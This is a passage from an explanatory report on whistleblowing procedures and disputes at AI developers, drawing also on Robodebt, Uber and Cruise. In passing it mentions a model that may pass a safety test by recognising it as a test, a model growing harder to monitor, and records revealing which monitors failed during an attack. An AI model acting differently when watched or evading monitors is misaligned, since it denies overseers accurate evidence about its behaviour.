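In the engineer's harder case, a model passed a properly run test, perhaps by recognising that it was a test. At OpenAI, this is clearly an AI Safety Concern, and she can raise it anonymously.

At Anthropic, it is less clear where she should take her concern. The company lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and the channel for RSP breaches. Her concern fits the forum best, but Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even when they break no specific rule. This is presumably the internal policy, so outsiders cannot check how it would apply to her.

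### The two companies' procedures compared

The table sets out what each company has published.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Recipient | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Integrity Line and others | Ordinary meetings first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer by default, with alternatives |
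| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response | Investigation of credible allegations | Review, not a formal investigation | Investigation |
| Reply to reporter | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends | No published deadline |
| When the board hears | Audit Committee, if serious enough | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance thinks it appropriate | Every quarter, and promptly for confirmed material risks |

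OpenAI accepts a wider range of concerns, while Anthropic's board is more certain to be told about the narrower range its policy covers. Anthropic's rule has an advantage for the stale test result because the board should learn of the report even if the officer rejects it. OpenAI's published policy lets Compliance decide whether a safety concern goes any higher. SB 53 separately requires both companies to share covered employees' reports with directors, but a concern from anyone else at OpenAI could stop at Compliance.

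### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

AIWI has examined both policies. It campaigns on this issue, so it has a stake in showing that publication leads to improvement and that companies still have more to do. Before OpenAI released the new version, AIWI discussed its criticisms of the 2024 policy with the company's leadership. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so it is hard to tell how much AIWI influenced the new version.

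AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, finds that the revised policy wholly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance because it had worried that the Legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, had too much control. It also praised the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines for replying to people who report concerns. AIWI gives OpenAI slightly too much credit for the deadlines, since they are part of the misconduct procedure.

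AIWI then compared the policy with SB 53. OpenAI had the main elements in place, including an anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation. It even appeared to let every employee use the anonymous channel for concerns under the Act, although the law requires this only for covered employees. But the policy did not mention four of the law's requirements:

- monthly updates for the person who reported
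- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- a yearly notice telling staff about their rights
- a separate process when the accused is a senior leader

These omissions matter because an employee deciding whether to report will probably read the policy and not the statute. If she thinks the vice-president might see her report, a law that forbids this doesn't help her. The omissions do not show that OpenAI breaks the law, and AIWI accepts that the company may do all four in practice.

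AIWI also found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. It doubts that a court would enforce OpenAI's promises beyond what the law already requires. American technology companies typically employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them for any lawful reason, and their contracts often preserve that right. OpenAI has not ruled out claiming that its lawyers' discussions of a report are confidential, which could deprive a dismissed employee of evidence.

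AIWI reviewed the December 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and called it partial. It wanted clarity on how the policy fitted with the company's unpublished rules, how far it covered research partners, and what legal basis Anthropic had for describing internal reports about the RSP as protected. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first leading developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system.

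AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which seems generous. SB 53 had become law less than three months earlier and required Anthropic to have a reporting process, though it does not require companies to publish their policies. AIWI's own campaign had also been pressing the company to publish since July.

#### Is it safer to avoid internal channels?

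AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they report a high-stakes concern internally. It cites the National Whistleblower Center, which tells insiders to be wary of internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally.

That figure is high partly because most people report internally first. AIWI puts the share at 75% among those who received SEC awards in 2021. The first percentage covers people who said their employers had punished them, while the second covers people who won awards. If both described the same group, people who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

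An employer also can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so a confidential report to a regulator is likely to be safer for the person who makes it. But a regulator may take months to act, while a manager or a Responsible Scaling Officer could stop Thursday's launch. The engineer's best choice depends on how urgent the danger is and whether she trusts the people who would receive her report. Legal advice is sensible in either case, if she can get it before the launch.

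### What the other developers have published

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, publishes an index that scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each worth 0 to 10 points. The institute drew on the EU directive and international guidelines, and added items specific to AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection, investigation, oversight of the system and AI safety.

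| Developer | What the public can read | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full policy for RSP breaches | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's code of ethics | 0.5 |
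| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0 |

A company gets no points for an item if the institute has no information about it. DeepSeek's zero therefore means that outsiders know nothing about its channels, though it may have some.

Small score differences near the top of the table mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy expressly provides for it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. The two scores cancel out because both items belong to the same group. Anthropic scored zero for such a channel, although it promises in its RSP to send reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. The institute may have considered a route for complaints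 about one executive too narrow.

The two outside assessments are also not fully independent of each other, because AIWI used data from the institute's index to check OpenAI's earlier policy against the company's reported practices.

Google DeepMind's score needs particular caution because the company did well partly by describing its policy in answers to the institute's survey. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, but the company has not published a full whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind received ten points, for example, for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, while Anthropic received none. Google may offer this protection, but an engineer at another company considering a job there could not read the terms. According to AIWI, an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing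 systems in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three.

Only Meta's personnel can read its full whistleblower and complaint policy, but the company summarises it in its public code of conduct. Meta told the institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and catastrophic dangers. Under this procedure, staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately reach Meta's internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. The institute gave Meta ten points for protecting reports about its safety framework, which seems high for an unfinished procedure. Meta was the only one of the nine companies to score for training staff on how to report.

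xAI has no public policy, and its score rests on answers it gave for the previous edition, published in winter 2025. Those answers described a person in charge of whistleblowing and some protection against retaliation. Like Google, xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which gives publishing the whistleblower policy as one example of how a company can make it readily available to staff. Because this is only an example, neither company necessarily breaks the code by keeping its policy private.

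Among the three Chinese developers in the index, only Alibaba has published anything relevant to whistleblowing. In its code of ethics, Alibaba tells employees to report breaches of the law or company rules to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, but the code has no provisions on AI safety. Z.ai answered the institute's survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions. The institute reports that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so employees there have little protection beyond their company's policy.

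Microsoft is not among the nine companies, but the institute names it as an example of a large company that publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics.

### The campaign to publish policies and results

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025. The campaign has more than 35 signatories, including lawyers, academics and former AI company employees. AIWI asks companies to publish at least their full policies, and then evidence of how well those policies work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints and the share of reporters who later left the company.

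The case for publishing the policies is strong. They describe procedures rather than model designs, so competitors would learn little of value. Staff who feel uncomfortable asking HR how to report a colleague could read the rules at home, and job applicants could compare employers. Outsiders can also point out mistakes, as AIWI did with the first version of OpenAI's policy. Preparing an internal document for release does take staff time. A company can also publish an excellent policy and then ignore it, but that is a reason to publish results as well, not to keep the policy private.

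None of the nine developers in the index publishes regular figures on how many reports it receives, how they end or how many people complain of retaliation. All nine scored zero for measuring whether their systems work. Anthropic comes closest to publishing such figures. In a review of the RSP with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it informally shared some information about the use of its channel, according to AIWI.

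Companies in other industries more often publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. Microsoft's figures show that a company involved in AI can do the same. But a total for a company that large would reveal little about AI safety unless AI concerns were counted separately from harassment, fraud and other issues.

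Developers do have one good reason to be careful about publishing figures on safety reports. If a company announced that it had received two reports in the spring and confirmed one, colleagues who remembered an engineer's objection could easily guess who had filed the report. Publishing yearly totals would lower this risk, as would waiting some months to publish them.

A year without reports could mean that staff followed every rule, or that they did not know about the channel or did not trust it. Surveying staff would help show which. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It records no such survey at any of the nine companies.

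Anthropic already counts reports of RSP breaches for its board's quarterly updates, so publishing a yearly total should take little extra work. OpenAI probably has similar figures for reports from covered employees, because SB 53 requires it to share those reports with its directors.

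## What happened to AI company staff who raised concerns

There are no published figures on how AI developers treat employees who raise concerns, so outsiders have to judge from the disputes that become public. In most of these, the employee and the company disagree about why the employee left. The best-documented dispute began at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

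On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had given two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager who had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand AI company employees, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition for pacing in July.

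On October 8, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. The table combines what Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* with their posts on X. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reasons in the middle column.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
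|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked in with his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

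Balesni's outside contacts were about a proposed agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed this work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. All three deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model becoming harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their work on the agreement.

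Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He received no written reasons and no details of what he had supposedly said or when.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that an investigation had found the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. It did not say which documents they had mishandled or which rules they had broken.

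The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). "Beyond" implies that some of the mishandling did involve such a group. Contact with METR was therefore probably part of the reason, as Korbak says, but the two sides still disagree about whether he broke a rule. He may have, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it a file without permission.

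The three researchers call the stated reasons a pretext, and Balesni believes the real offence was putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. The lack of written reasons supports their claim, since people who don't know the accusation cannot answer it. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. But no public evidence shows what the managers who fired them were thinking. Wang's case is also unclear, because opening an executive's email could be a real breach or a convenient excuse. METR should know what Korbak sent it, but declined to comment on the firings.

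The letter does not mention any report through the Integrity Line or other formal channels, so the case is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who use those channels. The case does show why it matters that California's SB 53 does not protect reports to an outside evaluator, even one the company has invited in.

#### What happened next

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. On September 12, Sam Altman had promised to give independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access.

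OpenAI kept working with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. But safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, for example, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An employee would stay longer and could follow a problem outside her original assignment.

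In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing four credible partners, but said the programme did not meet the September pledge. He hoped it would lead to something stronger. The researchers' fear of narrower access may thus have been partly right, though nobody can know whether OpenAI would have offered more if it had not fired them.

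*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed. The letter could embarrass OpenAI, but it could not force the company to reinstate anyone or hand over its evidence.

### How much may staff tell an evaluator?

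OpenAI has good reasons to limit what its staff tell outsiders. Records of the Hugging Face attack could show another attacker which monitors failed, and details of how a model works are valuable to competitors. An inbox may also contain other people's private information, regardless of who left it open.

Perhaps the company's strongest argument was about trust, when it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company lets safety researchers examine its most sensitive models only if it expects them to keep secrets. If it stops trusting them, it will probably give fewer people access, and those who lose access will no longer notice problems. Evaluators could lose access too, since a company that fears leaks has less reason to let them in.

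Korbak and his colleagues accept that limits exist, but they say staff can no longer tell where the limits are, and that conduct the company treated as normal one month seemed to justify dismissal the next. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and they say OpenAI made up its policies for it along the way. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both could be right, because a ban on sending out confidential documents may be clear in general but much less clear when the recipient is an evaluator whom the company has asked to read its confidential records.

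Suppose METR asks why a monitor failed, and an OpenAI engineer knows of a log that would explain it but that nobody has mentioned to METR. Her employer might want her to tell METR about the log, or might consider that a breach of its rules. If she has to wait a week for a lawyer's opinion, she may let the matter drop, and METR can't ask for a log it doesn't know exists. This is why informal contact with staff is valuable to evaluators, but vague rules are most likely to discourage that kind of contact.

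Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accusation is incomplete, because a company's agreement to work with an evaluator does not entitle each employee to decide what the evaluator sees. The article, whose authors help AI whistleblowers, argues more convincingly that voluntary oversight lets a company share what it likes and hide the rest. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, similarly argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

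Clearer rules would help both sides. A developer could list what staff may tell an approved evaluator without asking, what needs permission, who gives it and how soon. It could also promise not to punish anyone who follows the answer they receive, even if the company later regrets that answer. The fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Its protocols for embedded assessors now cover discussions with employees and how to handle disputes. But these protocols were written for four organisations with agreed projects, and someone in Balesni's position, negotiating with other companies, would presumably need different ones.

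### Why colleagues may go quiet whichever account is true

OpenAI's remaining staff know that the company fired three researchers who worked closely with outsiders on safety. The company has not explained exactly what the three did wrong, and the remaining staff cannot see the evidence against them.

If the researchers are right, their colleagues have reason to fear raising concerns. OpenAI's account is also worrying because, if true, it means experienced people broke a rule, apparently without realising it, while doing work the company had given them. Nobody has said publicly which rule they broke, so a cautious colleague would tell evaluators as little as possible.

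Suppose the engineer from the launch review works at OpenAI and wants to tell METR that the company launched a model on an old test result. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the researchers' firings were fair and a 20% chance that the company punishes awkward contact with evaluators. If it does, she puts her own chance of dismissal at one in four, so her overall risk is 5%. If she has been there for 13 months and would lose $1.8 million in unvested shares, her expected loss is $90,000 for passing on a fact that doesn't benefit her. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small doubt can silence someone who mostly believes her employer.

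A company that has fired someone for a good reason will find this fear hard to remove. Publishing the evidence could reveal the information the company wanted to protect, expose the employee's private affairs and invite a lawsuit. But the company could name the rule the employee broke and describe what the employee should have done instead. It could also let someone independent examine the evidence and publish a short verdict on whether the company had retaliated.

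The evidence that the October firings silenced anyone is thin. The fired researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They are well placed to hear from colleagues, but they are also parties to the dispute. In November, people familiar with OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal debates were still talking anonymously to Axios about unreleased models. That suggests the firings did not silence everybody, but it is weak evidence of how many people decided not to talk.

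### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. The company accused both of leaking, but it was unclear what they had leaked, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

*OpenAI #8*, by Mowshowitz, discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave that June. Aschenbrenner said he had annoyed OpenAI's leaders by sending board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak. He said the stated reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for comment. By his account, he had first removed what he considered sensitive. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. As with Korbak and Balesni, outsiders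 would need to see the documents and the rules in force at the time to judge who was right. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI had more than two years to make those rules clearer before it fired the other three.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the radio station KFGO. The order of events alone doesn't show why she was dismissed, since someone can both oppose a launch and mistreat a colleague. Settling the question would require personnel records and testimony from people who worked with both of them, none of which is public.

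The news broke in the same week that another OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans and explained her reasons in the *New York Times*. Unlike someone who resigns, a fired employee has to dispute the company's reasons for the departure before giving their own.

Timnit Gebru and Google disagreed about whether she was fired when she left the company in December 2020. Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. According to the AIWI case review, her manager approved the paper, but executives blocked its publication and Google pushed her out. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted Gebru's resignation after declining her conditions for staying. Gebru said that she had not resigned. About 7,000 people signed an open letter about her treatment, members of Congress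 made inquiries, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work.

### Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

In the most prominent case at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He did not claim that Anthropic had punished him, and it is unclear whether he had first raised his concerns internally.

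Two colleagues' reactions are more informative about Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) mentions no action against either of them, but it appeared only a couple of days later. Both were also senior, and neither was reporting a colleague.

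A short period without public disputes is weak evidence that a company treats people well. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported no new public whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic or OpenAI since its summer edition. Within a year, OpenAI was defending itself over two disputed dismissals.

At xAI, more than 30 current and former workers who label training data told reporters in 2025 that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had also raised concerns about such material, but the company did not act on them. xAI sent no reports of such material in 2024 to the American centre that collects them, while other AI companies sent 67,000. AIWI did not ask xAI for comment, and it is not known what happened to the safety staff who raised concerns.

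Leaks from Meta had clearer consequences. In August 2025, the press published an internal document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The leakers remained anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta found or punished them. Meta has used an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical book. The order could cost her $50,000 for each breach, according to a British member of parliament. Meta says she signed her non-disparagement agreement voluntarily.

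Neel Nanda's case at Google DeepMind is a modest counterexample. He signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter under his own name while working there. He too was criticising the industry in general, but AIWI's review still lists him as an employee.

Hardly any of these people reported a colleague. The nearest case at Google is a lawsuit by William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, who alleges that his supervisor marginalised and blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor for repeated misconduct, including being drunk at work. Huesman resigned in February 2024 and sued in November 2025, and Google had not responded to a request for comment. In 2021, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager of sexual assault after the company ignored her internal complaints. She lost her job three months later for allegedly spreading false information. Neither case concerned AI safety. The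 public record is therefore better evidence of how companies treat critics of their policies than of how they would treat an engineer who reported a teammate.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's case review

AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. The six are Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI), Frances Haugen (Facebook), Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru (Google), Lukasz Krupski (Tesla) and Shane Jones (Microsoft). Only Kokotajlo came from a company whose main business is building advanced AI models.

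All six tried internal channels before going outside. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google about a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google later ended the project. Jones warned about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale. Jones is the only one of the six who still works for the company he criticised. Three others founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Krupski won both his legal cases against Tesla and about £10,000, but is still out of work.

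AIWI reports that every named case led to some change at the company. This probably overstates how often complaints succeed, because people whose complaints change nothing seldom become well known. AIWI relied on public information and did not contact the companies. Its claims about influence also vary in strength. AIWI says in one passage of the review that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53, but in another that the direct link between his case and the law is unknown.

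The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six are from OpenAI and five are from xAI. One closely resembles the engineer's story. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. The insiders thought this important enough to tell a reporter, though testing earlier versions may have been harmless if they barely differed from the released ones.

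Anonymity did not make staff who raised concerns safe. In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare articles containing leaked information with internal records and work out which employees had access to that information. A company has a right to look for someone who leaked trade secrets, but the same tool could also be used to identify someone who told a reporter about a skipped test.

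AIWI concludes from its cases that anonymous disclosures are now far more frequent than named ones. The comparison is shaky because AIWI chose which cases to publish, and the named cases unfolded over years while the anonymous ones come from a single year. Named cases may also take longer to become public.

Like Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, AIWI's cases are a biased sample because they leave out concerns that companies dealt with quietly. For example, the public does not know who pressed OpenAI to shelve the Astra model that failed its safety tests, or how managers treated those people. If the engineer persuades the vice-president to rerun her test, there will be no resignation letter or case for AIWI to review.

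Quiet retaliation also leaves no public record. Suppose 200 employees at one company each raise a concern in a year. Managers settle 180 of the concerns fairly. In another 15 cases, the person who spoke up stops getting good projects and tells nobody. The last five people go to the press, and the company fires three of them. Someone relying on news reports would put the dismissal rate at 60%, when it is 1.5%. They would also miss 15 of the 18 cases of retaliation, which affected 9% of those who raised concerns.

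## Reporting in organisations that use AI

Most people who work with AI did not build it. Hospitals, police forces and benefits offices that use AI systems in their own work are deployers. An engineer at an AI developer who finds a copied test result learns of a danger before anyone gets hurt, but a nurse or benefits officer usually learns of it after a patient has waited too long or someone has received a demand for money they don't owe.

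Employees of organisations that use AI often can't tell what caused a problem. In a hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency, for example, a nurse might find a man with a dangerous infection near the bottom of the list. The nurse can't tell from the bedside whether the system misjudged him, a colleague typed in the wrong blood pressure or dismissed a warning, or managers set the system to raise fewer alarms because staff complained about the noise.

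A hospital's incident form could make it harder for a nurse to decide whether to report a suspected AI fault. If the form offers only "equipment failure" and "staff error", choosing the first sends her report to technicians, who will find that the computer works, and choosing the second means accusing a colleague. Five nurses who notice the same fault might file it under different headings, so nobody would see that it had happened five times. A box marked "AI involved, cause unknown" would let them report what they saw without blaming anyone.

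Some police misuse of AI is obvious to colleagues, but AI-written reports are harder to judge. A partner who sees an officer run a photograph of his ex-wife's boyfriend through facial recognition knows that the officer is abusing a system that works. But suppose software drafts an arrest report from body-camera audio and includes a threat that the suspect never made, and the arresting officer signs it. His partner can't tell whether he lied or just didn't read it.

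Officers may regard carelessly signing a report drafted by software as minor misconduct, the kind they are least likely to report. The standard police questionnaire predates both tools, but a police force could add careless signing and improper facial recognition searches to its own survey. It could also check the facial recognition logs for improper searches, and keep the software's first drafts to compare with the reports officers sign. To learn that the suspect made no threat, the force would still need the officer's partner to report it or somebody to watch the video.

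More is known about three earlier cases, from official inquiries, leaked documents and a company-commissioned investigation. Two involve companies that built their own self-driving cars, but the warnings were about what happened when the companies ran them on public roads.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. It automated a fixed rule simple enough to apply with a calculator, and used no machine learning.

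The rule compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year, so the scheme spread that income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Spread over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count this as unreported income for the time she was on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

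Officials had evidence of problems with Robodebt before the scheme began. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging income differed from those staff worked out manually. A government lawyer had also advised that the method might be unlawful.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on these debts, raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, months before the department launched the online version of the scheme. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote, as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She also went to her director and assistant director, and on January 25, 2017, she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official.

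On the same day, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The royal commission into the scheme later found that this statement was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times, and the scheme continued until 2019.

Taylor's warning therefore reached the top of the department but went no further. The royal commission concluded that Campbell already knew in 2015 that the proposal put to the cabinet was misleading, and had stayed silent because the minister wanted the savings. An employee in Taylor's position needs someone outside the department to tell. The Australian ombudsman's office investigated the scheme in early 2017, but the commission found that two departments acted to deceive the office. An outside investigator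 should interview frontline staff as well as ask managers for documents.

It is unclear how many of Taylor's colleagues objected at the time. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions claiming that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. People wrote these accounts after the scheme had become a national scandal, and some staff still would not give their names. Hindsight may have made the writers' earlier doubts seem firmer.

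The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, and one of her failings was not responding sufficiently to whistleblower complaints, according to The New Daily (2024). Treating this failure as misconduct gives managers a reason to respond to future whistleblowers like Colleen Taylor. But the findings came years too late to help the people who had received the debts, and the government penalised only the four officials who still worked for it.

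The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving managers a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. The same approach would suit AI systems, because staff who deal with wrong results every day may notice a pattern first.

### Uber

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that tested Uber's self-driving cars, sent a warning to the head of the self-driving unit, the vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers, according to Gizmodo. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that some of the backup drivers, who sat in the cars to take over if the software failed, appeared to lack proper training or vetting.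 Five days later, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver may have been watching a television show.

Miller chose his recipients well, since they included the people who could have taken the cars off the road. The email proves that he warned them, but not what they did in the next five days. They had little time to retrain the drivers, but enough to suspend testing. Miller was about to leave for another job, so he had less to fear from his bosses than most employees would. The public learned of the warning only that December, when the news site The Information published the email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the site had confirmed his claims with current and former Uber employees.

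Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller also proposed putting a second person back in each car. A co-driver could have told a distracted colleague to look up, or reported them if they kept getting distracted. Nobody can know whether a co-driver would have saved Herzberg, but a company that leaves one person alone with an AI system removes the colleague most likely to notice when that person stops paying attention.

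### Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities about its October 2023 crash in San Francisco. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings, which include a detailed account of the day after the crash.

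| Time on October 3 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts in a chat channel with 77 members that the car may have moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | Two meetings discuss the dragging, with 109 people between them and more in five conference rooms |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging |
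| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video, which shows the dragging |
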